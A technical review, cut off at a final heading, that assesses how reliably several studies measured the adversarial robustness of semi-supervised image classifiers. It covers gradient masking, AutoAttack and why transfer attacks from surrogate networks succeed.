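On CIFAR-10, the Pseudo-Label classifier labels 86% of clean images correctly, more than any of the five methods does on CIFAR-100, but it keeps only 3% of that accuracy under PGD-10. The comparison across datasets is loose because the number of classes and the surrogate both change. But it shows that Pseudo-Label can be accurate on clean images and still lose nearly all of that accuracy under attack, so its low clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 is a poor explanation for its losses there. Jo and colleagues did not run the other four methods on CIFAR-10 or SVHN, so it is unknown whether the gap between Pseudo-Label and the rest is as wide on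 those datasets.

A better test of the rule would keep the method fixed and vary the classifier's accuracy. Wang, Tu and colleagues came close to this when they trained four semi-supervised methods on CIFAR-10 with between 250 and 4,000 labels and attacked each classifier with white-box FGSM. More labels raised FixMatch's clean accuracy from 91.9% to 94.8%, but lowered its accuracy under attack from 73.9% to 31.0% at the largest ε they tried. The other three methods followed the same pattern. At the smallest ε, classifiers trained with more labels remained more accurate under attack.

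They hypothesize that a network trained on fewer labels has less abrupt boundaries between classes, so moving an image a little changes the answer less. The experiment has its own weaknesses, mainly that FGSM takes only one step. Still, the relation within each method was the reverse of the one the five-method table seems to show, so clean accuracy alone is not a usable guide to attacked accuracy.

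### Is the transferred attack as damaging as a white-box one?

Jo and colleagues write that their gray-box attack degrades performance about as much as white-box attacks do. The fair comparison is between the two FGSM rows, which differ only in the network that supplies the gradient.

Of the five methods, only Pseudo-Label loses nearly as much accuracy to transferred FGSM, which doesn't require the model's weights, as to white-box FGSM. It loses 50.6 points to the transferred attack, 92% of the 54.7 points it loses to the white-box one. FixMatch loses 32.3 points to the transferred attack and 54.0 to the white-box one, and FlexMatch loses 31.9 and 57.9. Across the four methods other than Pseudo-Label, the transferred attack does between 55% and 73% of the white-box damage, and accuracy is 11 to 26 points lower under the white-box attack.

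Against four of the five methods, transferred PGD-100, a gray-box attack with 100 steps, leaves 12 to 24 points more accuracy than white-box FGSM, which takes only one step. The exception is Pseudo-Label, which keeps 2.6% accuracy under transferred PGD-100 and 8.8% under white-box FGSM. The true gap between gray-box and white-box attacks is probably wider, because a single step makes little use of full access to the network.

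If an attacker can download the labelled images, hiding the weights of a Pseudo-Label classifier gives almost no protection, but hiding the weights of a FixMatch or SimMatch classifier makes this attack much less effective. Jo and colleagues' attacker trained the surrogate only on labelled images. A more ambitious attacker could also collect unlabelled images and train the surrogate with FixMatch, but the experiment did not test how much more damage that would do.

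### Slips and gaps in the published figures

The paper has no error bars and does not mention repeated training runs, so readers cannot tell how much the figures would change if the models were retrained. It also contains several inconsistencies, some much more serious than others.

Jo and colleagues write that they trained on 10,000 of CIFAR-100's 60,000 images and tested on the remaining 50,000. Taken literally, that leaves no unlabelled training images except the test images themselves. The usual split is 10,000 labelled and 40,000 unlabelled images for training and 10,000 for testing. They most likely used this split and described it carelessly, since the clean accuracies agree so well with published results that used it.

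The formula for robust accuracy probably contains a misprint. As printed, it counts how often the target predicts the same label as the surrogate on an attacked image, but it should count how often the target predicts the true label. A high score under the printed formula would mean that the target shared the surrogate's mistakes, which would reverse the ranking of the five methods. The white-box results cannot have come from this formula. In a white-box attack the surrogate is the target, so the two would always agree and every entry would be 100%, but the actual entries range from 8.8% to 39.3%.

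Some numbers also differ between tables. For Pseudo-Label on CIFAR-100, the table comparing methods gives an accuracy of 3.49% under PGD-10 and 2.57% under PGD-100, while the table comparing datasets gives 3.41% and 2.73%. These small differences could come from separate runs, since PGD starts from a random point. The FGSM figure of 12.92% is harder to explain, because the table on surrogate size lists it for a smaller network, WRN-28-6, and gives 11.08% for WRN-28-8.

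Their results for object detectors, which locate and name the things in a picture, raise a similar doubt. Four entries in the detector table repeat numbers from the table on surrogate size to two decimal places. The detector table reports the precision of detections and the other reports a classifier's accuracy, so a copying error is much more likely than coincidence.

The largest mismatch in the classifier tables is 1.84 points, in the FGSM figure. Errors this small cannot explain the gap of more than 43 points between Pseudo-Label and the other methods under transferred PGD-10. But 1.84 points is larger than the differences among FixMatch, FlexMatch and ReMixMatch under every transferred attack, which is another reason to treat those three as tied.

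Jo and colleagues list Mean Teacher among the methods they compared but give no results for it. Mean Teacher takes its targets from a second copy of the network, whose weights are a running average of the first copy's weights.

### What other groups measured

In *Weakly Supervised Contrastive Adversarial Training for Learning Robust Features from Semi-supervised Data*, Zhang, Wu and Yang (2025) tested Mean Teacher as an undefended baseline. They trained it three times and attacked it with full access to its weights. With 10,000 labels on CIFAR-100, its accuracy fell from 66.8% on clean images to 0.09% under a twenty-step PGD attack.

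Their repeated runs also give a rough idea of the error bars that Jo and colleagues left out. Mean Teacher's clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.4 points, and its accuracy under FGSM on CIFAR-10 varied by 1.0 point. If FixMatch, FlexMatch and ReMixMatch vary by similar amounts, their ranking could easily change between runs.

Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, did the same for FixMatch on three datasets. Both groups set ε to 8/255 and added AutoAttack, a standard set of three white-box attacks and one that uses only the network's outputs. The table shows their results in percent.

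| Source | Method | Dataset and labels | Clean | PGD-10 | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | FixMatch | CIFAR-100, 4,000 | 59.72 | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Ye and colleagues | FixMatch | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 95.08 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Ye and colleagues | FixMatch | SVHN, 1,000 | 97.40 | 6.70 | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Zhang, Wu and Yang | Mean Teacher | CIFAR-100, 10,000 | 66.76 | – | 0.09 | 0.01 |
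| Zhang, Wu and Yang | Mean Teacher | CIFAR-10, 4,000 | 87.97 | – | 1.00 | 0.00 |

On CIFAR-100, FixMatch kept 47.6% accuracy when Jo and colleagues ran ten steps of PGD on a surrogate model, but only 0.3% when Ye and colleagues ran them on the target itself. Ye and colleagues trained with fewer labels than Jo and colleagues, and their clean accuracy of 59.7% is low for FixMatch, which reached 53.6% with a tenth as many labels in the FlexMatch experiments. But weak training cannot explain the collapse, because their CIFAR-10 classifier had 95% clean accuracy and fell just as far. FixMatch's 47.6% therefore depends on the attacker having only a poor substitute for the target, and it gives no assurance against someone who obtains the weights.

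Classifiers withstand short attacks somewhat better on house numbers than on photographs. Under ten white-box steps, FixMatch kept 6.7% on SVHN and almost nothing on the CIFAR datasets. Pseudo-Label also had its highest retention on SVHN. The advantage disappeared in longer attacks. Ye and colleagues found 0.3% left after forty steps.

*DAD++* (2023), a paper on protecting trained classifiers without access to their training data, reports results for undefended FlexMatch and FixMatch classifiers under white-box PGD. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 94.8% to zero for FlexMatch and from 92.7% to zero for FixMatch. On SVHN, both ended below 1%. FlexMatch had started at only 70.8% there, which is consistent with its trouble with rare digits. These networks were much smaller than a WRN-28-8.

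Results in an undated manuscript by Wang, Tu and colleagues seem to contradict all of this. They report that under a hundred steps of white-box PGD with ε = 0.3, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.4% to 84.9% for FixMatch and from 90.9% to 84.1% for ReMixMatch. If pixel values ran from 0 to 1, this ε would be almost ten times the 8/255 that reduced FixMatch's accuracy to zero.

They do not state the scale, but their FGSM results make a range of 0 to 1 very hard to believe. At ε = 1.0 on that range, a single step can push every pixel value to its minimum or maximum and destroy the photograph. Yet their FixMatch classifier trained with 250 labels still got 73.9% right at that setting. On a scale from 0 to 255, ε = 1.0 would be one grey level, and that accuracy would be unsurprising. The PGD attack with ε = 0.3 would then be about 27 times weaker than one at 8/255, and so small that it would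 disappear when pixel values are rounded to whole grey levels. The 0 to 255 scale is an inference from these numbers, but it would explain the FGSM result. If it is correct, their figures do not show how ReMixMatch would perform at 8/255.

The only usable white-box figures for SimMatch and ReMixMatch are the single-step ones from Jo and colleagues, 39.3% and 27.3% respectively. Such figures may be a poor guide to accuracy under stronger attacks. Zhang, Wu and Yang found that on CIFAR-10, Mean Teacher kept 43.6% accuracy under FGSM, a single-step attack, while a network trained only on the labelled images kept 4.4%. Under twenty steps of PGD, their accuracies fell to 1.0% and 0.0%.

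The five-method table of February 2024 is the latest comparison found that tests several of these methods under the same attack at a known bound. No FGSM or PGD results were found for two newer methods, FreeMatch, which adjusts its confidence thresholds during training, and SoftMatch, which weights each image instead of using a cut-off. *Re-Evaluating the Impact of Unseen-Class Unlabeled Data on Semi-Supervised Learning Model* (2025) compares both with Pseudo-Label, FixMatch and FlexMatch, but it tests robustness to unlabelled images from classes that the labelled images lack. As the ratio of such images rose from 0 to 1, Pseudo-Label was among the steadiest, with accuracy falling from 42.1% to 41.3%. SoftMatch fell from 45.5% to 40.8%, FreeMatch from 45.5% to 35.4%, and FixMatch from 44.1% to 17.6%.

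## How far can the reported robustness figures be trusted?

Low accuracies under attack are easier to trust than high ones, because an attack may fail to find adversarial examples that exist. A better search could lower the SimMatch classifier's 53.93% accuracy under transferred PGD-10.

### The lowest figure is the one that counts

A white-box attacker may submit any image in the box around the original. That includes images computed on some other network, because having the target's weights does not stop anyone from also training a surrogate. The result of a transfer attack therefore limits robust accuracy just as the result of a white-box attack does:

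robust accuracy ≤ lowest attacked accuracy under any attack with the same ε

Transferred PGD-100 lowers the upper bound on Pseudo-Label's robust accuracy from 8.78% to 2.57%. The row that Jo and colleagues label "white-box" therefore does not show the worst case for this method, though the label could suggest that it does.

They also attacked three object detectors and three segmentation methods, which assign a class to every pixel, and trained each of them once with 1% of the labels and once with 5%. In all twelve cases, transferred PGD-100 again left a lower score than the white-box attack. The detector Unbiased Teacher, trained with 1% of the labels, had a precision of 5.98 under the white-box attack and 0.69 under the transferred one. As with Pseudo-Label, the white-box attack was one-step FGSM.

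For SimMatch the white-box figure of 39.33% is the lowest in the table, so it is the best bound available. Jo and colleagues could have tightened it without running another attack. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if it survives all the attacks and not just one of them:

robust accuracy ≤ share of images classified correctly under every attack tried

Transferred PGD-100 left 51.55% of the images correctly classified. If, among the images that SimMatch classifies correctly when clean, surviving this attack were independent of surviving white-box FGSM, only about 26% would survive both. The attacks probably succeed on many of the same images, since an image far from any class boundary withstands both, so the true share is likely between 26% and 39%. The published averages do not allow a more exact figure.

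The 39.33% figure is a bound at 8/255 only if Jo and colleagues used the same ε for FGSM as for PGD, which they do not state. If they used a larger ε for FGSM, the best remaining bound is the 51.55% from PGD-100.

SimMatch's accuracy would probably fall much further under a stronger attack. FixMatch kept 23.28% accuracy in the same white-box test, but Ye and colleagues' FixMatch classifier kept only 0.34% on the same dataset after ten white-box attack steps at 8/255. Nothing SimMatch adds to FixMatch is designed to resist worst-case perturbations.

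### How a gradient can mislead an attacker

A white-box attack sometimes fails even though harmful perturbations exist, because the gradient it follows carries too little information. This is called gradient masking. Confident networks seem likely to have this problem, and we can use the mathematics of the loss to determine when they do.

A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit and written z(c) here. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

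p(c) = exp(z(c)) / Σ exp(z(k))

The cross-entropy loss for an image of class y is then

L = −ln p(y) = −z(y) + ln Σ exp(z(k))

Differentiating with respect to the logits gives p(y) − 1 for the correct class and p(c) for each wrong class. The probabilities sum to 1, so p(y) − 1 equals minus the sum of the wrong classes' probabilities. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓL = Σ p(c) × (∇ₓz(c) − ∇ₓz(y)), summed over the wrong classes c

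A gradient-based attack on the cross-entropy loss changes the image to raise each wrong class's score relative to the correct class's, weighting each wrong class by its probability. If the network is nearly certain of the correct class, all these weights are tiny.

Suppose the three-input cat and dog classifier from the FGSM example has weights (2, −1, 0.5) that give the logit for "cat" minus the logit for "dog". When the network correctly classifies a cat with a probability of 0.60, the gradient of the loss is −0.40 times these weights, or (−0.8, 0.4, −0.2). At a probability of 0.9999, the gradient is (−0.0002, 0.0001, −0.00005), which is 4,000 times smaller.

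Training on hard pseudo-labels pushes a network into this region. At a probability of 0.9999 the loss is still 0.0001, so further updates keep raising the confidence. Lee measured an average entropy of 0.007 on unlabelled digits, which for a choice between two classes corresponds to a top probability of about 0.9991. The same applies to FixMatch and FlexMatch, which also train on hard targets, and to any classifier that learns from ordinary labels.

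A small gradient does not weaken FGSM or PGD, because they use only its sign. The signs in the example are (−, +, −) at both confidences, so FGSM takes exactly the same step. Multiplying the loss by any positive constant doesn't change the signs either. With more than two classes, some signs can change as confidence grows, because the balance among the wrong classes also shifts, usually towards the strongest competitor. The gradient still points towards a real rival class, so the attack is only slightly weaker.

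Rounding can do more damage. Most networks compute with 32-bit numbers, and the largest such number below 1 is about 0.99999994. Once the correct class leads the others by more than about 17 logits, its probability rounds to exactly 1 and the term p(y) − 1 becomes zero. The terms for the wrong classes keep the computed gradient from being zero, but it has lost the part that would lower the correct class's score, and its signs may be wrong. At a lead of roughly 100 logits, the wrong classes' probabilities also round to zero. The gradient and its sign are then zero, so FGSM returns the original image unchanged. A probability of 0.9999 corresponds to a lead of only 9.2 logits, so confidence around that level causes neither problem.

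Defensive distillation, an early defence, trained networks in a way that made their logits very large, which stalled attacks based on the cross-entropy gradient. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) computed their attack from the logits instead and fooled the distilled networks on every image they tried.

A curved loss surface misleads an attacker in a different way. The gradient gives the slope at one point, and the slope a little further on may be quite different. Suppose that changing one input by t, with t between −0.1 and 0.1, gives the correct class a lead of

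0.2 − 10t + 100t²

The lead initially falls as t increases from 0, so FGSM moves all the way to t = 0.1, where the lead is back at 0.2 and the network still classifies the image correctly. At t = 0.05, however, the lead is −0.05 and the classification is wrong. An attack with steps of 0.025 reaches this point on its second step, but a test using only FGSM would count the image as robust.

Curvature in the loss surface can also make PGD miss adversarial examples. The loss may rise gently towards a local maximum where the classifier is still correct, while an adversarial example lies in the opposite direction, beyond a dip in the loss. Starting from several random points helps, as does using a perturbation from another network, whose loss surface may not have the same dip.

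Curvature probably also explains why Mean Teacher's accuracy fell from 43.6% under FGSM to 1.0% under twenty steps of PGD in Zhang, Wu and Yang's tests. Rounding is an unlikely explanation, because PGD computes its first steps from the same kind of gradient and would have stalled as well. In *mixup* (2017), blending training images similarly reduced errors under white-box FGSM but gave no robustness to its iterative version. The one-step white-box figures for SimMatch and ReMixMatch deserve the same caution.

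### Checks for a failed attack

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially.

They also listed symptoms that should make a reader suspicious: one-step attacks do more damage than attacks with many steps, transfer attacks do more damage than white-box ones, random noise finds errors that the gradient attack missed, or raising ε fails to make the attack more successful. The clearest symptom is that the classifier keeps some accuracy even when ε has no limit. An attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog, so any remaining accuracy shows that the attack isn't working properly.

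Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) drew on this experience to write a longer checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. Among other things, they ask researchers to state the perturbation bound precisely, add attack steps until further steps stop helping, plot accuracy against ε, and include at least one gradient-free attack. They also recommend scoring each image by its most damaging attack, which gives the tighter of the two bounds above.

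The table shows some of these checks for three of the experiments on ordinary semi-supervised classifiers. The last column covers the manuscript by Wang, Tu and colleagues, whose results are unusually high.

| Check | Jo and colleagues | Ye and colleagues, FixMatch | Wang, Tu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| More white-box steps do more damage | One step only | Yes: on SVHN, 6.70% after 10 steps and 0.32% after 40 | Slightly: FixMatch at 86.75% after one step and 84.93% under PGD |
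| White-box beats the same attack transferred | Yes, for FGSM on all five methods | No transfer attack | No transfer attack |
| Accuracy falls to zero as ε grows | One ε for PGD | Already zero at 8/255 | No: up to 73.85% left at the largest ε |
| An attack without gradients | None | Yes, as part of AutoAttack | None |

The like-for-like comparison in Jo and colleagues' data is mildly reassuring. If gradient masking were severe, gradients from the surrogate would do more harm than gradients from the target itself, but they do less for all five methods. Transferred PGD-100 does beat white-box FGSM on Pseudo-Label, but this is not a sign of masking, because the two attacks differ in the number of steps as well as in the network. The white-box row still does not measure robust accuracy, because a one-step attack can miss many harmful perturbations even when the network's gradients are perfectly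 informative.

Going through such a checklist by hand takes judgement, and researchers testing their own defence have little reason to try hard. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, automated much of the work with AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case the accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points.

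AutoAttack combines four attacks with different weaknesses. Two are versions of PGD that choose their own step size. They start with large steps and halve them when the loss stops improving, so a badly chosen step can no longer make a network look robust. One of these uses the cross-entropy. The other uses a loss that does not depend on how large the logits are:

DLR loss = −(z(y) − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

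Suppose the logits are 10, 4 and 2, and the first belongs to the correct class. The DLR loss is −6/8, or −0.75. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves the loss at −600/800, or −0.75, but makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish. The runner-up's probability is about 0.0025 with the original logits, and after the multiplication it is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to zero. A network with logits inflated this way would defeat plain PGD but not PGD with the DLR loss.

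The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer and then checks whether it fits inside the box. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change if it moves the network's output closer to a wrong answer. It never computes a gradient, so gradient masking cannot stop it. AutoAttack counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it.

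Ye and colleagues tested five adversarial training methods on three datasets and found that accuracy was between 2.5 and 12 points lower under AutoAttack than under forty steps of PGD, with the largest gaps on SVHN. Results that rest on PGD alone therefore deserve some caution. *ARMOURED* (Lu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021), for example, reports substantial gains under PGD for a group of networks that never train on adversarial examples. Such gains could come from real robustness or from a loss surface on which PGD works poorly, and an attack that doesn't use gradients helps to distinguish the two.

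For ordinary semi-supervised classifiers, AutoAttack mostly gives much the same results as PGD. In Ye and colleagues' tests, FixMatch's accuracy was at or near zero under PGD and zero under AutoAttack. In *DAD++*, FixMatch's accuracy on SVHN was 0.96% under PGD and 0.01% under AutoAttack, while FlexMatch's fell from 0.13% to zero.

These zeros are unusually solid evidence. Accuracy under AutoAttack is normally only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks and one designed for a particular model may lower accuracy further. But accuracy cannot fall below zero, so when an attack reaches zero, the bound is exact. The robust accuracy of Ye and colleagues' FixMatch classifiers at 8/255 is therefore known, while that of the hardened networks may be lower than reported.

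### Do fewer labels make a classifier more robust?

Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude from their CIFAR-10 experiments that semi-supervised classifiers withstand strong attacks better when they learn from fewer labels. They contrast this with supervised learning, where earlier work found that more labelled data helps. Their manuscript is undated but cites the FixMatch paper, so it is from 2020 or later.

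The main evidence is the FGSM result at ε = 1.0, where FixMatch keeps 73.85% accuracy with 250 labels and 30.99% with 4,000. The PGD results cover only classifiers trained with 500 labels, and FixMatch keeps 84.93% accuracy there at ε = 0.3.

Whether these accuracies are believable also depends on the unstated pixel scale. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the accuracies are hard to believe, because a perturbation of ε = 1.0 would erase the photograph. They would be unsurprising on a scale from 0 to 255, where ε = 1.0 is one grey level.

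Some researchers rescale pixel values to run from −1 to 1. Many standardise them by subtracting the dataset average and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10 when values run from 0 to 1. The table converts both settings into grey levels. A limit of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale allows a change of eight grey levels.

| Pixel scale | ε = 1.0 in grey levels | ε = 0.3 in grey levels | Are FixMatch's 73.85% and 84.93% plausible? |
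|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 255 | 76.5 | No |
| −1 to 1 | 127.5 | 38 | No |
| Standardised | About 64 | About 19 | No |
| 0 to 255 | 1 | 0.3 | Yes |

Only the last row fits. This is an inference from the results, which an error in the attack code could also have produced. *Understanding the Role of Mixup in Knowledge Distillation* (2022) provides some outside support. It reports that white-box FGSM reduced an ordinary CIFAR-100 network's accuracy from 69.14% to 48.80% at ε = 0.003 and to 39.00% at ε = 0.005. If those ε values are on the 0 to 1 scale, one grey level lies between them, and the network would keep roughly 56% to 71% of its clean accuracy there. Wang, Tu and colleagues' classifiers keep between 29% and 82% of theirs at ε = 1.0, a range that is wide but believable for a single grey level.

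Another of their results counts against the inference. They ran the same attacks with the same settings on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and report 57.28% accuracy under FGSM and 49.55% under PGD. They don't report accuracy on clean images, but ordinary networks classify more than 98% of these digits correctly. A change of 0.3 grey levels could not plausibly halve that accuracy, but a change of about 24 grey levels could, which is what ε = 0.3 would mean on standardised digits. So either the digits were preprocessed differently from the photographs, or something else is wrong with one of the two experiments.

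Their tables also conflict slightly. With 500 labels, Mean Teacher has 68.26% accuracy at ε = 0.1 in one and 69.66% at ε = 0.3 in the other, although the larger ε should lower accuracy more. Retraining could explain a difference of this size.

Whatever the scale, the fall in accuracy with more labels is large and appears in every method they tried. Besides Mean Teacher, MixMatch and FixMatch, they tested SNTG, which trains a network to give the same answer for images that resemble one another. Dividing their accuracies at ε = 1.0 by the clean ones gives the following retention in percent:

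| Labels | Mean Teacher | SNTG | MixMatch | FixMatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 82 | 77 | 80 | 80 |
| 500 | 67 | 68 | 68 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 35 | 36 | 35 | 36 |
| 4,000 | 29 | 30 | 32 | 33 |

The methods keep strangely similar shares of their accuracy under attack. With 250 labels, Mean Teacher and FixMatch both keep about four fifths, although their clean accuracies are 70% and 92% and they use unlabelled images in quite different ways. With 1,000 labels, the shares for all four methods are within about a point of each other. In Jo and colleagues' white-box FGSM results, by contrast, the share ranges from 14% for Pseudo-Label to 50% for SimMatch with the number of labels held fixed.

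At this strength of attack, the number of labels may matter far more than the method. But something else may have changed along with the number of labels, such as the length of training or the attack settings. The manuscript does not describe the runs in enough detail to rule this out, and it gives one figure per classifier with no error bars.

Gyawali, Ghimire and Wang (2020) provide the closest thing to a second measurement in *Enhancing Mixup-based Semi-Supervised Learning with Explicit Lipschitz Regularization*. They trained MixMatch on CIFAR-10 with 250, 1,000 and 4,000 labels, using five random seeds for each, and attacked the networks with white-box FGSM. The results are captioned as accuracy but appear to be error rates, because they rise with ε and are lower for a modified method that the paper describes as more robust.

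At ε = 0.007, MixMatch has an accuracy of 32% with 250 labels, 46% with 1,000 and 42% with 4,000. Dividing by clean accuracy gives 37%, 51% and 45%, which leaves the order unchanged. For the same method and numbers of labels, Wang, Tu and colleagues report accuracies of 71%, 31% and 29% at ε = 1.0. These figures show robustness falling as labels are added, but if read as error rates, they would show it rising.

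Gyawali and colleagues do not state their pixel scale either. If it runs from 0 to 1, their ε is 1.8 grey levels, fairly close to the one grey level inferred for the other experiment, so a difference in attack strength would not easily explain why the 250-label model ranks last in one experiment and first in the other. If the figures are accuracies, as the caption says, that model ranks first in both. But accuracy would then also rise from 68% to 75% when ε becomes ten times larger, which would make the attack untrustworthy.

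The variation between training runs is another reason for caution. With 250 labels, Gyawali and colleagues' results at ε = 0.007 had a standard deviation of 10 points, compared with about 2 points for the larger label sets. A single run with so few labels can easily be far from the average, although chance alone is unlikely to produce the same trend in four methods.

One common objection to the label-count claim is that FGSM is a poor guide to robustness when the loss surface bends within the box of allowed perturbations. This objection is much weaker if pixel values run from 0 to 255, because a box of one grey level leaves the surface little room to bend. In Wang, Tu and colleagues' comparison at ε = 0.3, PGD with up to a hundred steps lowered accuracy by between 0.3 and 3 points more than FGSM did.

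On that reading, the claim covers very little, because it would concern changes of at most one grey level, an eighth of the bound in the other experiments. At 8/255, FixMatch trained with 4,000 labels has a robust accuracy of zero. Training with 250 labels could only match that or exceed it by an amount that nobody has yet measured.

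## Why does an attack built on the labelled images transfer so well to Pseudo-Label?

The damage from a transfer attack depends on how closely the surrogate's gradient aligns with the target's, how steeply the target's loss rises, and how far the target's images lie from a class boundary. Any of these could make Pseudo-Label vulnerable. Close gradient alignment with the surrogate is a plausible explanation, but Jo and colleagues did not measure it across the five methods.

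### What a borrowed gradient can do

Let g be the gradient of the target's loss with respect to the pixel values, and h the gradient of the surrogate's loss. A small perturbation δ raises the target's loss by about δ · g, which is the change in each pixel value times the slope of the loss there, summed over the image. FGSM on the surrogate sets δ to ε · sign(h), so

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × Σ g(i) × sign(h(i))

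Perturbing pixel value i raises the target's loss by ε|g(i)| if the two gradients have the same sign there, and lowers it by the same amount if the signs differ. The size of the surrogate's gradient doesn't affect this change.

Take three inputs, a target gradient of (0.5, −0.3, 0.2) and ε = 0.1:

| Signs of the surrogate's gradient | Calculation | Rise in the target's loss |
|---|---|---|
| (+, −, +), all correct | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) | 0.10 |
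| (+, −, −), third wrong | 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2) | 0.06 |
| (−, −, +), first wrong | 0.1 × (−0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) | 0 |
| (−, +, +), first two wrong | 0.1 × (−0.5 − 0.3 + 0.2) | −0.06 |

A white-box attack always achieves the 0.10, because it takes its signs from the target's own gradient. A wrong sign weakens the attack slightly where the target's loss is nearly flat and much more where it is steep. If the first two signs are wrong, the perturbation lowers the target's loss instead of raising it.

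The relative strength of the transfer attack is the transferred rise divided by the white-box rise, which is 60% with the third sign wrong. For a real image with 3,072 values, the relative strength equals the cosine of the angle between the two gradients if their components follow correlated bell curves centred on zero. The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated.

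An attack can transfer even when the cosine is low. With a cosine of 0.14, a transferred step at 8/255 does about as much as a white-box step at 1.1/255. That still changes the predicted class of every image that lies within one grey level of a boundary in the worst direction. With ordinary classifiers, many images lie that close.

All of this assumes that the target's gradient stays roughly constant over the step. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026), which attacks models that take both images and text, makes a similar assumption to prove that one attack transfers better than another. The proof covers a single gradient step and assumes a limit on how fast the target's gradient can change.

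### Three factors behind transfer

Jo and colleagues take their explanation from *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* by Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), who derived the rule above for several ways of measuring a perturbation and drew three factors from it.

The size of the target's gradient determines how much a white-box step can raise the target's loss, and a transferred attack can raise it by at most that much. How close the attack gets to this limit depends on gradient alignment, the cosine between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. Transfer also depends on the variability of the surrogate's loss surface, which is how much the loss at a given image changes when the attacker retrains the surrogate on a different sample of images. If it changes a lot, the attack may move the image towards a peak that exists only in that one surrogate.

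Demontis and colleagues tested these factors on handwritten 8s and 9s, among other data. They trained the targets on 5,900 images and the surrogates on a separate 5,900, and repeated the experiment ten times. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, each in a simple version with strong regularisation (a penalty that keeps the learned function smooth) and a more complex version with little or no regularisation. For every type of classifier, the simple version had smaller gradients and made fewer errors under white-box attack. Simple versions were also better surrogates on average. Alignment correlated with the ratio of transferred to white-box error, as the rule predicts.

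None of these surrogates shared a training image with its target, and surrogates trained on a fifth of the data, about 1,200 images, did similar damage. Publishing the labelled images may therefore not be what exposes a semi-supervised classifier, because an attacker with other pictures of the same kind might do just as well. But telling 8s from 9s is far easier than classifying CIFAR-100 images, where 100 labelled images per class are not many to learn from. A direct test would train one surrogate on Pseudo-Label's labelled images and another on 10,000 different CIFAR-100 images, then compare the damage.

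Demontis and colleagues also warn against comparing gradient sizes across learning algorithms. In their experiments, the classifier with the largest gradients was not the most vulnerable. The same caution applies to comparing Pseudo-Label with FixMatch, because they train on different losses even when they use the same network.

### Why separate networks agree at all

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace adversarial examples to what they call non-robust features. These are patterns in the data that predict the class very well, but they mean nothing to a person and a tiny change can reverse them. Training a network for accuracy encourages it to use such patterns. Two networks trained on similar pictures will learn many of the same ones, even if they start from different random weights, so a perturbation that reverses them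 fools both. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) accepts much of this account but argues that the non-robust features rely on the same underlying patterns as the robust ones.

On this view, agreement should fall when two networks learn from differently altered images. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* on CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18 as the surrogate and a VGG-16, a different convolutional network, as the target. They trained networks on plain images and with four alterations. Mixup blends two images and their labels. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to the patch's area. Cutout blanks out a random patch and keeps the label. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged and moves some of the label's probability from the correct class to the others.

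The table gives the cosine between the gradients and the percentage of attacks that fooled the target, first for a surrogate trained on plain images and then for one trained like the target.

| Training of the target | Cosine, plain surrogate | Fooled, plain surrogate | Cosine, matched surrogate | Fooled, matched surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.141 | 71% | – | – |
| Cutout | 0.135 | 76% | 0.140 | 79% |
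| CutMix | 0.056 | 79% | 0.064 | 55% |
| Mixup | 0.038 | 69% | 0.160 | 54% |
| Label smoothing | 0.014 | 72% | 0.022 | 47% |

The 71% success rate against the plain target is for PGD with a perturbation bound of 8/255. The paper doesn't state the bound for its other success rates, but they are consistent with 8/255.

As expected, Cutout barely changes the cosines, and the alterations that mix or soften labels reduce them sharply. The success rates do not fall with them. An attack from a plain surrogate fools the Mixup target almost as often as the plain target, although the cosine is less than a third as large. Against the target with label smoothing, the attack works just as well as against the plain target, although the cosine is a tenth as large.

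When they held the target fixed and varied the surrogate, however, cosine did correlate with success. Over all the surrogates they tried on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the correlation was between 0.71 and 0.88, depending on the target. Alignment is evidently a good guide to which surrogate an attacker should use, but it is a much poorer guide to which target will resist, which is what we need to know to compare Pseudo-Label with FixMatch.

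The first-order rule suggests a reason. Changing the surrogate changes only the signs of the perturbation, while changing the target changes how steep the loss is and how far each image lies from a decision boundary. Mixup and label smoothing discourage a large lead for the correct class, so targets trained with them may be so easy to fool that even a poorly aligned perturbation is enough.

### Pseudo-Label as a near-copy of the surrogate

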